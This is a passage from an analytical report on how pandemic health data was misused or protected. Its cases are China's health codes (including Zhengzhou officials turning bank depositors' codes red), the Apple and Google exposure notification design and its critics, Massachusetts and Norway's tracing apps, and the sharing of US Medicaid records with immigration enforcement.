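Shaanxi required health code checks at airports, railway stations, workplaces, housing compounds, shops and hospitals. At some entrances a guard looked at the colour on the visitor's phone. At others, Liu explains, the visitor scanned the entrance's QR code, and the app uploaded the visit to a server and displayed the visitor's current colour. The second method let the authorities record movements and stop someone whose code had been green that morning but had since changed.

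The codes were not formally compulsory, but Medical Xpress (2022) reported that moving around China without one was effectively impossible. In Henan, people with a red code had to report it immediately to the neighbourhood office or the disease control centre, and were treated in hospital or quarantined in a central facility, according to a Zhengzhou newspaper (Wang and Wang, 2021).

The health code system made mistakes, so staff had to be able to correct it. Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 users in spring 2020. One of them, a student in Tianjin, had his code turn red for no apparent reason. He appealed by phone, and it turned green at two in the morning without explanation. Other interviewees got past guards with old screenshots. Local officials also overruled green codes, telling a journalist from near Wuhan to stay at home for two more weeks and saying that the colour came only from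 "big data" and local policy would decide. The sample was small and young, and later enforcement may have been stricter.

Procedures for correcting a code varied. In Fujian province, according to Su, neighbourhood staff checked a disputed yellow code, the local epidemic office stamped the request, and the province changed the colour. Users in Fujian and Shanghai could also look up the reason for their code. In Chongqing, staff from the data, health and telecoms departments handled appeals alongside staff from the police and the political and legal departments, the Communist Party bodies that oversee public order. Any system that judges people automatically needs a way to overrule it, but in Zhengzhou, officials concerned with public order used such access to turn green codes red.

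### Zhengzhou, June 2022

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan shut down their online services, and customers across China could not withdraw their savings. Burke and colleagues report that local media put the frozen funds at 40 billion yuan. Some customers planned to protest at the provincial banking commission in Zhengzhou.

One of them, Xu Zhihao, had tested negative in Tianjin and obtained a Henan health code before he travelled. His code turned red when he scanned the QR code at Zhengzhou station. A station employee called security, and Xu said police took him to a basement to quarantine. Three others joined him there, and all four had come about their money. Other depositors told Luo (2022) that their codes were green when they left home and turned red at the station. Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some people's codes were still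 green on arrival and turned red after officials identified them as aggrieved depositors.

Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) reports that a district epidemic office first said the red codes had gone only to people who had not reported their arrival three days in advance. That could not explain why people who had stayed at home also received them. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* quotes a woman in the coastal city of Qingdao, who said her Zhengzhou code turned red on 11 June when she scanned a QR code for that city. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left town.

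The city's discipline inspection and supervision authorities, which investigate Party members and officials, opened an inquiry on 17 June and published the result five days later. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the inquiry found that 446 of the 1,317 bank customers with red codes had scanned a venue code in Henan, and the other 871 were outside the province.

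Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, neither of whom held a medical post, had made the decision. Feng ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre and was also a senior official on the Party's political and legal affairs commission. Zhang, his deputy, headed the city's Communist Youth League. They asked three others, also without medical posts, to make the customers' codes turn red when scanned in Henan: Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, officials responsible for social stability and health code management, and Yang Yaohuan, a deputy manager at the city's data company.

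| Person | Part in the affair | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | took the decision | dismissal from Party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | took the decision | serious Party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | carried it out | serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | carried it out | demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | carried it out | demerit |

These were all disciplinary penalties. Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. In Singapore, by comparison, misuse of tracing data was a crime.

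The figure of 1,317 is probably a minimum, because it counts only bank customers and the city had no reason to exaggerate it. One depositor in Zhengzhou said four relatives on her household registration also got red codes on 14 June, and all five codes turned green again that day after heavy press coverage.

The inquiry did not explain how the officials had obtained the customers' details from four banks. It blamed the decision on two people acting without authorisation, although others must have helped to enforce it. Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed protesters and sent them home.

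Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that on 8 July, after the punishments, nine depositors from different provinces said their codes had turned red again. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, found hers red at six in the morning. She rang the Zhengzhou hotline two hours later, and the code turned green within minutes. One depositor said about 400 of them had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade the night before.

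The upgrade may have caused it, but a random fault is unlikely to have singled out depositors who lived in different provinces. More likely, the system still held some record that flagged them, and either the upgrade or an official reactivated it. Even if the upgrade did so by accident, the city had probably not cleaned up the system after its inquiry.

### Other cases

The case of Yang Jiahao, a former wealth manager in Guangzhou, is less certain. In early September 2022 he bought a train ticket to Beijing to lodge complaints with the central government. Burke and colleagues report his account of what followed. The evening before his trip, he had dinner with a woman he described as a handler, someone state security hires to watch potential troublemakers. The next morning the health authorities reported a COVID-19 case less than a kilometre from the restaurant. Under city rules his code should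 have turned yellow, but it turned red, even though he tested negative. The authorities ordered him into quarantine, and someone put a paper seal on his door.

The timing of Yang's code is suspicious, and its colour was wrong if he described the rule correctly. But the account is his own, and the city's police and disease control centre did not answer the reporters' questions. People with no dispute with the government, like the student in Tianjin, also got unexplained red codes. Yang's case is plausible but unproven, whereas in Zhengzhou the authorities admitted the abuse.

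In February 2022 police in Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, sought to upgrade the local health code so that they could search the PCR test results of anyone in China in real time. Burke and colleagues obtained the procurement records from ChinaFile, a magazine published by the Asia Society. Beijing Beiming Digital Technology, whose parent company is government-owned, won the contract without competition. It was hired to connect the police app to a national database run by the State Council, China's cabinet, and the records describe the link as fulfilling a national directive.

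The records are good evidence that police wanted this access and that the government supported it, but they do not show what officers searched for. Police helped to enforce quarantine, so looking up test results could have been part of the pandemic response, but the link would also have let them look up people who interested them for other reasons. There had been signs of police involvement from the start. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* cites a New York Times analysis which found that a health code app sent data to the police.

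### A false result instead of a leak

In the Zhengzhou case, information flowed into the health code system when officials used bank customers' details to decide whose codes to change. No one has shown that health data left the system. Encrypting the test results, deleting location histories sooner or barring detectives from the database would not have prevented this, because the officials needed only the ability to set one person's result by hand and guards who would act on it.

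*Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19* describes official notices in China that barred the use of pandemic data for other purposes, and the rules in Shaanxi and Chongqing repeated the ban. The inquiry found that the five officials had broken Henan's regulations on changing codes. As in Mainz, the rules gave critics a clear standard but did not stop the officials, who controlled the system. The authorities acted only after depositors had complained online and to the press.

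Israel also used phone tracking to order individuals to isolate at home, but they did not have to show their tracking result to enter shops. In China, one change in a database could bar a person from trains, offices and supermarkets, and the guards at the entrances could not tell if the change was false.

If a federated health network gave people a pass of this kind, calculating the result on the owner's watch would make tampering harder, because an official would have to alter the software or its instructions rather than edit a central record. That advantage would disappear if a central server issued the pass or could override it. The network would be much safer without a pass. If it had to produce one, every manual change should require a medical reason, leave a record that an outside body can inspect, and be explained to the person affected.

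### After December 2022

An apartment fire in Urumqi in November 2022 killed at least ten people, and many blamed the lockdown rules. After protests in several major cities, the government limited health code checks to places such as schools, hospitals and nursing homes. In December it said it would close the national code used for travel between provinces. Local codes lasted longer, and restaurants, offices and gyms in Beijing were still asking for them that month, according to Burke and colleagues.

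What happened to the codes next varied by place. The telecom companies closed the national itinerary code on 13 December and said they would delete its data. Guangdong shut down several functions of its code in February 2023 and promised to delete the related data, and the city of Wuxi announced in March that it had destroyed more than a billion pandemic records. Shanghai kept its code as a general pass for city services. Chongqing's rules had required officials to destroy the data "or properly dispose of" it after the epidemic, so destruction was not mandatory. More than 300 cities had codes, and these few announcements do not show what the others did.

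Ideas for putting the codes to other uses appeared as early as 2020, when TechNode noted that the national standards mentioned a possible "medical history code" for treatment and elderly care, and that Hangzhou had already drawn criticism for trying to extend its code. By 2022, some provincial apps could link health, location and even credit information, according to Burke and colleagues. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch expected the health apps to outlast the pandemic as tools of social control.

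Some of the pandemic's methods returned in summer 2025, when chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease, broke out in the southern city of Foshan. *Measures put in place to curb Chikungunya fever* (Wang, 2025) reports that anyone buying one of 47 medicines, including ibuprofen, had to scan a QR code to verify their identity. Zhuang notes that the authorities had registered medicine buyers during the COVID-19 pandemic to find unreported cases. Charter 97 (2025), a Belarusian news site citing Bloomberg, adds that Foshan also used mass testing and tracked travel histories. None of these accounts mentions a coloured code or a pass for entering buildings. Foshan ended its emergency response on 26 August, according to *Foshan ends emergency response to Chikungunya outbreak as cases drop* (China Daily, 2025).

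There is also no sign that the codes returned when COVID-19 infections rose in 2026. In July, a researcher at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention described the disease as a common respiratory infection and advised people to wash their hands and ventilate rooms, according to TMTPost's *国家疾控局：全国新冠病毒疫情总体上处于低流行水平* (2026).

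## The Apple and Google exposure notification system

Apple and Google announced their exposure notification system on 10 April 2020. They designed it so that officials would have no database of contacts to consult or alter, whereas officials in Zhengzhou could turn a depositor's code red because they controlled the database behind it. Kendall (2026), an Oxford epidemiologist who worked on the British app, writes that more than 80 countries eventually adopted the Apple and Google system.

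Several European governments had already begun work on centralised apps, but they were hindered because Apple does not let an app use Bluetooth in the background without its approval. Britain piloted a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020 and abandoned it in June for one built on the Apple and Google system. In his evidence to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser*, Fraser (2025) gives several likely reasons for the switch, including privacy, the two companies' support and the first app's trouble on iPhones. Fraser advised the teams behind both apps but took no part in the decision.

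### From a random key to a warning

Ines and Paul are again sitting at neighbouring tables, this time with exposure notification switched on. Neither has given anyone a name or phone number. Once a day, each phone generates and stores a random 16-byte number, the temporary exposure key. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) divides the day into 144 ten-minute intervals. The phone can calculate a separate 16-byte identifier for each interval by running the key and the interval's number through a standard cipher. Anyone who has the key can recalculate all 144 identifiers, but without it nobody can tell that two of them came from the same phone.

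Ines's phone broadcasts its current identifier about four times a second, with a few encrypted bytes that include the strength of its transmitter. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020), the phone changes the identifier at random intervals of 10 to 20 minutes. It changes its Bluetooth address at the same moment, so that an eavesdropper can't use either one to link successive values of the other. Because the changes average 15 minutes apart, the phone broadcasts only about 96 of the day's 144 possible identifiers. Paul's phone listens at least every five minutes and stores what it receives, with the time and signal strength. Both phones keep 14 days of data.

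If Ines tests positive and agrees to share her keys when the app asks, her phone uploads up to 14 of them to a server, which adds them to a list that every participating phone downloads regularly. Paul's phone calculates up to 14 × 144 = 2,016 identifiers from her keys and looks for them in its log, allowing for clock differences of up to two hours. If it finds any, it calculates a risk score from the length of the contact, the signal strength and a few other factors. It gives his app the score and the day of the contact, but not the matching key, and the app displays a warning.

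Sending keys instead of identifiers greatly reduces how much data each phone downloads. Ines's 14 keys take up 224 bytes, whereas her 2,016 identifiers would take up about 32,000. If 10,000 people reported an infection on one day, every phone would download roughly 2 megabytes instead of more than 300. Publishing keys slightly reduces privacy, because someone who had recorded Ines's broadcasts in several places could use a key to link them. They could only link broadcasts from the same day, since the next day's key is unrelated.

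None of the 2,016 identifiers contains a name, even in encrypted form, and, unlike TraceTogether, the system has no user numbers that an authority could decrypt.

### One phone, two phones and the server

If detectives seize Paul's phone, unlock it and extract everything the operating system has stored, they will find two weeks of identifiers with times and signal strengths. Two hours beside Ines will have left about eight identifiers, and nothing in the log shows that they came from one phone. Twenty phones in range for the same two hours would have left about 160. The log might disprove Paul's claim that he was alone at nine o'clock on Friday, but it contains no names, phone numbers or places. Detectives who can unlock a phone can usually learn far more from its messages and photos.

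Paul's phone also holds its own daily keys. If police seize Ines's phone as well, they can use those keys to calculate every identifier that Paul's phone could have sent and search her log for them. A match shows when the two phones were near each other, for how long and roughly how close. That would be strong evidence against two suspects who deny having met, although Bluetooth passes through walls and a phone is not always with its owner. The cipher does not prevent this, because a phone makes the same calculation before it shows a warning. Police who arrested ten people could compare 45 pairs of phones without asking a company or health authority for anything.

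This works only for people police already suspect, and only if police get the phones within two weeks. In Singapore, by contrast, police could use one phone to identify people they had not suspected.

Police would learn the least from the server. It holds the keys of people who tested positive and chose to share them, and it sends the same keys to everyone. The main risk is that it could also keep a record of each upload, including the internet address of Ines's phone. Google's cryptography specification forbids the server to keep such metadata after publishing the keys, but the cryptography doesn't enforce this, so users have to trust whoever runs the server. An operator who kept the addresses could help police learn that Ines had been infected. Police could then check whether she had been near any phone in their possession, but they could not find out whom else she had met.

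### Hoepman's critique

Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, was not reassured by this, mainly because Apple and Google put the function in the operating system. If it were entirely within a health ministry's app, users could remove it by deleting the app. Instead, they can switch it off, and it is off by default, but they can't remove it. Hoepman called this a "dormant functionality for mass surveillance" that either company could turn on. The companies also control how phones generate the keys, so users have to trust that the keys are random and that neither company will ever retrieve them.

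In one of Hoepman's scenarios, police investigating a murder report the victim's phone as infected. Its keys go onto the public list, and every phone that was near the victim finds a match. Some people might welcome that, he writes, but the same method could expose a whistleblower or a journalist's source.

This scenario would fail at the last step in the system Apple and Google released. Everyone whose phone had been near the victim, possibly including the killer, would get a notification advising them to get tested, and the police would learn nothing. To identify anyone, the police would need an app that secretly reported its matches to a server along with the user's identity. Hoepman shows that a government could write one. The operating system asks for consent before it releases a user's own keys, but not each time it checks for matches. Such an app could also test the keys of particular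 people one by one. The companies limited an app to six checks a day, which would slow this down, but Google allowed health authorities' test accounts on Android a million checks a day. A government could also leave cheap Bluetooth transmitters with known keys at an abortion clinic or a gay bar, report them as infected and learn whose phones had been there.

Apple and Google prevent this by deciding which apps may use the system. Hoepman regards that as a procedural safeguard, not a technical one. He also objects that two companies without public oversight were telling elected governments how to trace contacts.

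The companies responded in Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* by promising that only public health authorities would use the system, and only to manage the COVID-19 pandemic. Singapore and Western Australia had also made promises, so this promise alone should not persuade anyone.

A better reply is that the companies already had this power. They write the operating system, which can read anything on the phone, and they already decided which apps could use Bluetooth. Hoepman accepts that a malicious app could do the same and more without their system. But he thinks a ready-made function on most of the world's phones makes the potential harm much greater, and that it detects physical contact far more reliably than GPS or phone-mast records. He also concedes that the design leaves police and intelligence agencies no central database they could easily consult.

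Hoepman is right that the companies hold the power and that no outsider can fully check how they use it. But his scenarios require a government to get a rigged app past both companies and then hope that no researcher analyzes it, whereas detectives in Mainz only had to ask a health office for data.

### No known police use

No case of police using exposure notification data has come to light. 9to5Mac noted during the Mainz affair that faking an infection would not have worked on this system because it does not track locations. More importantly, the system returns no names. If the Mainz health office had reported an invented patient, some phones would have shown a warning, but the detectives would have had no list of names. This protection does not extend to features outside the Apple and Google design, such as the QR check-in that some countries added to their exposure notification apps.

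Police cannot have obtained a bulk list of contacts, because nobody had one, but the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that they never compared data from seized phones. Western Australia's auditor could count police requests because officers had to apply to the health department. A forensic examiner comparing two seized phones would have needed no permission beyond that for the seizure, and the comparison might appear only in a case file. Nobody seems to have searched such files systematically. The two-week limit probably kept such comparisons rare, since police often seize phones long after the events they are investigating.

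### Identifiers in the Android log

In April 2021 it emerged that exposure notification on Android phones had been writing to the system log, a running record that helps engineers diagnose faults. OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-31815* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, explains that the log contained the rotating identifiers and Bluetooth addresses of devices. Ordinary apps can't read the log, but many phones come with apps from the manufacturer or network operator that can, and some send the log data to third parties. These companies could have worked out a user's past locations and contacts, and sometimes whether the user had been infected.

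A company that received logs from many phones could make the two-phone comparison on a large scale. It could match the identifier one phone had sent with the same identifier in another phone's log, and it might already know who owned both phones.

The entry rates the severity as low, at 3.3 out of 10. It describes what an attacker could do but does not report that anyone had done it. Google said it had begun distributing a fix several weeks earlier. The security conference slides for *Log* (Lyons, Gamba and colleagues, 2023) summed up the problem as "Solid algorithm, but…". Experts who checked only the published protocol would have missed the fault, because it lay in the surrounding software. A federated health network would run on the same phones, alongside the same pre-installed apps, so its designers would have to check the phones and apps as well as the cryptography.

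### MassNotify

In April 2021 Massachusetts released an exposure notification app called MassNotify, which only about 5,000 people downloaded, according to a later lawsuit. In June Google added the function to Android phones in the state as a setting. Some owners then found an app they had not installed, which had no home screen icon and appeared only in the full list of apps. In November 2022 two men sued the state's health department. One of them lived in New Hampshire and only travelled to Massachusetts. The lawsuit alleged that the state had worked with Google to secretly install the software on more than a million phones, and that it came back after people deleted it.

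The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2023) states that the setting did nothing until the owner turned it on, and that the health department received only totals, such as how many phones were taking part and how many warnings they had shown, never names or locations. The plaintiffs' lawyers, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, argued that installing software without permission was itself an unconstitutional search, and that using the phones' storage took private property without compensation. The plaintiffs also claimed that the software recorded nearby devices even when the owner had not switched it on.

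A federal court refused to dismiss the case, according to the lawyers' account in Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Court Upholds NCLA Suit Against Massachusetts Covid Contact Tracing App*. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Agrees to Delete Data Collected by Covid ‘Spyware’* (2025) reported that the two sides had proposed a settlement. The court sent it back the next month because the planned announcement would have reached too few people (Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Covid Data Settlement Rejected Over Newspaper Size* (2025)). In the final settlement in spring 2026, the department agreed to destroy all the data it had received through MassNotify and, for five years, not to install similar software on Android phones without the owners' permission (StateScoop's *Massachusetts public health agency settles contact-tracing app lawsuit, agrees to delete data*). The proposed settlement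 included an exception for installations that the law authorises, according to Bloomberg Law's November report. The department also had to certify the destruction in writing, according to California Insider's *Massachusetts agrees to delete data from app it secretly installed during pandemic*.

The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Wins Deletion of Data from Covid Spyware* (2026) says that the software "tracked and recorded the movements and personal contacts" of phone owners. The evidence for that is thin. By the state's account, the plaintiffs alleged no facts showing that officials had read any phone's logs, and the protocol gives health departments no way to read them remotely. The article also calls the settlement a precedent, but a settlement does not decide the constitutional question. Its complaint about consent is much stronger, because the state and Google put dormant software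 capable of surveillance on people's phones without asking. This was close to what Hoepman had warned about, although nobody is known to have used the software for anything but health.

The system had closed long before the settlement. The Association of Public Health Laboratories, which ran the national servers for participating American states, shut them down when the federal health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. Phones could no longer upload or download keys, so warnings stopped everywhere at once. Officials had no central archive of contacts to delete or preserve. The setting stayed on people's phones, however, and Massachusetts could not remove it remotely. Google told the state that removing it would require a system-wide update of all Android phones, so the health department published instructions for owners who wanted to uninstall it.

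### Norway's two apps

Before adopting the Apple and Google system, Norway launched a centralised app, Smittestopp ("infection stop"), on 16 April 2020. It used both GPS and Bluetooth. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021) describes how phones uploaded their owners' locations and contacts to a central store every 20 minutes, whether or not anyone was infected. The app recorded phones within ten metres, although only those within two metres counted as close contacts. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health kept the data for 30 days, although only the last 14 were relevant to tracing. The app could send warnings in only three test municipalities but collected data in all 356.

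Smittestopp also combined warnings with epidemic monitoring, so people who wanted warnings had to let the institute analyse their movements. In its privacy assessment, the institute added research, a purpose that neither the regulation behind the app nor the information for users had mentioned. This was the beginning of function creep, even though the data never left the health service.

In June 2020 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority gave notice that it intended to ban the processing of the data, for reasons that went beyond privacy. Only about 14% of people over 16 were using the app, and there were so few infections that the institute could hardly check whether warnings reached the right people (European Data Protection Board, *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app*, 2020). Bjørn Erik Thon, who headed the authority, said the app's legality "hinges on its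 public benefit". In Rhineland-Palatinate, by contrast, the state kept Luca running after its health offices had almost stopped using it.

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health switched off the app within days and deleted the data, but did not accept the criticism. In *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp*, its director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, said the decision would weaken Norway's preparedness and its control over transmission. DataGuidance reports that the institute also defended central storage as a way to make tracing accurate. The regulator confirmed the ban that summer. It had acted while the app was running and before any known misuse, whereas the commissioner in Rhineland-Palatinate could only reprimand prosecutors after the event.

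In October 2020 the health ministry ordered a replacement, which came out under the same name on 21 December. It used the Apple and Google system and code from the Danish app, and by October 2021 people had downloaded it just over a million times. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* describes the new version as harmless but probably useless.

### What health agencies could not learn

Fraser makes a broader version of this criticism. Privacy was often the main consideration in the design of the apps, and as a side effect most countries either did not evaluate theirs or collected too little detail to tell whether they had helped. Privacy also limited how well the apps could estimate risk. In summer 2020, British researchers showed that phones could detect whether a contact was indoors or outdoors, which matters a great deal for an airborne virus, but privacy rules kept this feature out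 of the app. Fraser's team also thought a central record of contacts could have helped officials understand and respond to superspreading, though they considered public trust more important.

Some gaps had causes other than privacy. Health officials chose to have the British app use the existing rule, which defined a risky contact as 15 minutes within two metres. Fraser thinks they missed a chance to test that rule.

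The app for England and Wales shows how much a country could learn within the same protocol. With advice from the Information Commissioner's office and an ethics group, its designers collected anonymous data from the phones. Fraser's team then used two methods to estimate how many cases the app had prevented in its first three months, and got 284,000 and 594,000. Kendall attributes much of the uncertainty to the limited data. For the first full year, the central estimates were 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 10,000 deaths prevented. The researchers had helped to design the app they were evaluating, although they published the results in peer-reviewed journals. Lokshina and Lanting (2026), however, review several countries in *COVID-19 digital proximity-tracing applications* and conclude that such apps did little to reduce transmission, because too few people used them and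 health services integrated them unevenly.

Kendall's team also analysed 7 million contacts without needing to identify anyone. Members of the same household accounted for about 6% of contacts but 40% of transmissions. The median exposure lasted about 40 minutes, compared with six hours for exposures that led to an infection. The app data showed changes in the epidemic's growth at least five days before other estimates did. A federated health network would have a similar purpose, and the analysis suggests that health agencies in other countries learned little partly because nobody had planned an evaluation.

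### What epidemiologists want next

On 19 November 2026 a group at Oxford published *Digital pandemic preparedness* (Kendall, Abeler-Dörner and Fraser, 2026), a white paper on the next contact tracing system. Its 21 authors include Jason Bay, who led the work on TraceTogether's protocol, and Wolfgang Emmerich, whose company built the second British app, so they have experience of both centralised and decentralised designs. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers urge significant ‘peacetime’ investment in contact tracing apps* summarises the argument. At least 90 countries used tracing apps during the pandemic, with about 600 million users in total. Some apps had no measurable effect, and many arrived only after the first wave and shortly before the vaccines.

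The authors want governments to have apps ready from the first days of an outbreak, with public trust and rules for their use already in place. They also want closer links with testing and systems that work across borders. Kendall's own account adds that the next system should use data from the phones to refine its estimates of which contacts are risky while it is running.

These are reasonable aims, and the British figures support them, but pursuing them would weaken two of the protections that exposure notification had. A system that learns needs more information about each contact than Apple and Google allowed, and a system that is always ready can't have a sunset clause that removes it when an epidemic ends. Kendall and Fraser want the infrastructure to exist between pandemics, which is what worried Hoepman about code in the operating system. Governments could reduce the conflict by keeping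 the software inactive until a parliament votes to switch it on for a fixed period. Phones would still carry the dormant function, so its safety would depend on who could activate it.

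## United States: Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

The American case is about health records, not contact tracing. In June 2025 the federal government began giving immigration officers data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These records had protections much like those of the tracing systems, including a public promise and legal limits on how the data could be used. A court order and separate storage were added later. There was no emergency to justify acting quickly, and because many states sued, court filings document what happened to each protection.

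### Pandemic purchases

During the pandemic, federal health authorities bought analysis and data from companies. Burke and colleagues report that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed two contracts with Palantir in 2020, together worth $24.9 million, to support its response. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought phone-location data covering at least 20 million devices, which it could use to estimate how much worse the epidemic would have been without stay-at-home orders.

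An agency that buys location data does not need a production order or an app that people trust. The phones' owners had presumably agreed to tracking by some unrelated app, so using the data for health was already a change of purpose, which few of them are likely to have noticed. But nobody has shown that police or immigration officers obtained either the location data or the records Palantir handled for HHS in 2020.

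### The promise and the agreement

States run Medicaid jointly with the federal government and send enrolment records, including addresses and immigration status, to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency within HHS. From at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had a published policy of not using these data for immigration enforcement, and CMS had a similar policy. According to a letter from five senators published by Senator Markey's office (2026), federal health websites assured applicants that immigration officers would not be allowed to use the information they gave about their status.

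CMS began sharing Medicaid data with ICE in June 2025 without telling the states or patients, and the Associated Press then revealed it (CT Mirror, 2026). The states allege that the first transfer included names, addresses, Medicaid numbers, immigration status and possibly health information. Some agency staff objected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. On 9 July, HHS and ICE formalized the arrangement in an agreement that gave ICE direct access to two CMS databases with records on more than 78 million people.

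The data-sharing agreement gave ICE far more than it seemed to want. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard the states' case, thought ICE was mainly after the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he wrote that CMS appeared to have granted "unfettered access to all information about all Medicaid patients". Both parties to the agreement answered to the same president, so neither had much reason to insist on the limits such an agreement is supposed to set.

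Up to this point, the case was plain function creep, since the agencies had broken a public promise without any open decision.

In Victoria, health officials could refuse police requests for check-in records because they held the records themselves. The American states had collected the Medicaid records, but CMS already had a copy, so a state that objected could only sue. Keeping records with the states would not protect patients everywhere, though. In June 2026 a judge temporarily barred Tennessee from giving immigration authorities information about hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children in a healthcare assistance programme, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now* (2026).

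A federated health network could keep every temperature reading on its owner's watch and still hold a register of users' names and addresses, the kind of information ICE wanted from Medicaid.

### The first injunction

Twenty states, led by California, sued on 1 July 2025. Wisconsin and the governor of Kentucky joined in August, bringing the number to 22. They argued that the transfer broke the Privacy Act, HIPAA (the main federal health-privacy law) and the rules that limit the use of Medicaid data to running Medicaid. They also made constitutional claims and argued that the agencies had changed their policy improperly.

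On 12 August Chhabria barred Homeland Security from using the suing states' data for immigration enforcement, and HHS from sharing the data for that purpose. He ruled on the narrowest of the states' grounds. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that reverses a policy people rely on to think the change through and explain it. He found no sign that, before what he called a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal", the departments had weighed the disruption to Medicaid or considered giving ICE only addresses.

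This victory might not last, because the injunction would lapse 14 days after the departments completed a proper decision-making process, and Chhabria saw nothing categorically unlawful in Homeland Security obtaining health data. In a footnote, he doubted that CMS could have kept to its policy if Homeland Security had insisted on the data. If he was right, the assurance to patients had always depended on ICE not asking, much as Singapore's promise about TraceTogether did not protect the data from a production order. The American agencies had nevertheless kept their promise for about twelve years, much longer than any tracing app existed. A health network meant to run for decades would have to survive several changes of government.

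### The government's statute and the states' reply

On 21 November 2025 HHS published its reasons and said it would resume sharing (Bloomberg Government's *HHS Details Intent to Share Medicaid Data With ICE Officials* (2025)). It relied mainly on a provision of immigration law requiring that information in any federal department's records about the identity and location of "aliens" "be made available" to Homeland Security on request. In an accompanying memo, ICE gave "little to no weight" to the expectations of people in the country unlawfully, and noted that immigrants are generally already required to give the government such details.

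The states replied that a right to ask for data did not give CMS authority to hand them over. They also pointed to four privacy laws or sets of rules. Chhabria rejected most of this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 29 December. A right to receive data would be meaningless, he wrote, if other agencies could refuse. The privacy rules did not help the states either:

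- The rules under the Affordable Care Act covered data from the insurance marketplaces, which ICE had not requested.
- The Privacy Act and the HIPAA regulations allowed disclosure for law enforcement. The Privacy Act in any case protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.
- The Social Security Act allowed disclosures that another federal law provides for.

The states' most interesting argument concerned the last of these. The Social Security Act forbids disclosure "except as" the agency's regulations prescribe "and except as otherwise provided by Federal law". The states read this as two conditions, so that CMS would have needed its own regulation before sharing anything. Chhabria thought this would let CMS block an order from Congress by never writing the regulation. The wording seems to favour him, since two phrases beginning with "except" are more naturally read as two exceptions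 than as two conditions.

The legal limits on how the data could be used failed because each one either gave way to law enforcement or other statutes, or did not cover the data at all. In Australia, by contrast, the COVIDSafe law overrode police powers.

Chhabria wrote that the departments' documents were "hardly masterpieces" but met a very lenient standard. The sharing he then allowed was more open than the transfers of June 2025 because it rested on a published decision. It is still doubtful that it passes the test for an open change of purpose, because HHS announced it only after the press and a court had intervened, and on the judge's reading HHS could not have refused.

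### What the December order allowed

While the case continued, the only data HHS could share from the 22 states were Medicaid data about people not lawfully residing in the United States. Even then, it could share only their citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If HHS could not separate these details from protected information, it had to withhold all of the data. The judge applied the same limits to ICE's use of data it already had.

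Chhabria barred everything else because the departments' plans were "totally unclear". At a hearing on 9 December, the government had said ICE could obtain data only on people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but it said in a later brief that its policy did not rule out data on citizens. He could not tell whether the policy would even let ICE see medical information. California was disappointed that any sharing could go ahead but welcomed the limits, according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025).

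The order did not protect patients in the other 28 states, which include Texas and Florida. Chhabria had said in August that the plaintiffs could probably have asked him to suspend the policy nationwide, but they had asked him to protect only their own data.

### The January files

CMS was allowed to resume sharing on 6 January 2026 (Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*). CMS violated the order the next day.

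ICE had sent CMS a list of people it wanted information about. CMS removed those whom Medicaid records identified as citizens and returned data on the rest. The government later explained that the file covered people whom the database showed as non-citizens. CMS had applied the wrong filter, because many non-citizens live in the country lawfully, including green card holders, refugees and people on visas. The file contained data on millions of people, some of them in the country legally.

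On 9 January ICE asked for the records of refugees in Minnesota, and ten days later CMS sent a spreadsheet on 5,948 of them. Refugees are lawfully admitted to the United States, so it is hard to see how the request fitted the order. CMS later found that about 50 of the people in the spreadsheet were recorded as US citizens or nationals. HHS had acknowledged in a published notice that the Privacy Act protects citizens.

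The states, which knew none of this, asked the government to confirm that it would not share the data of anyone lawfully present, so that they could tell patients. The government's replies appear in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. On 6 February the government said it believed it was complying, but that having a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present. Two weeks later its lawyer wrote that ICE was still trying to "wrap its arms around" the edge cases in a "large and complex data set". The government could not say who was in the file, although that was the deciding question under the order.

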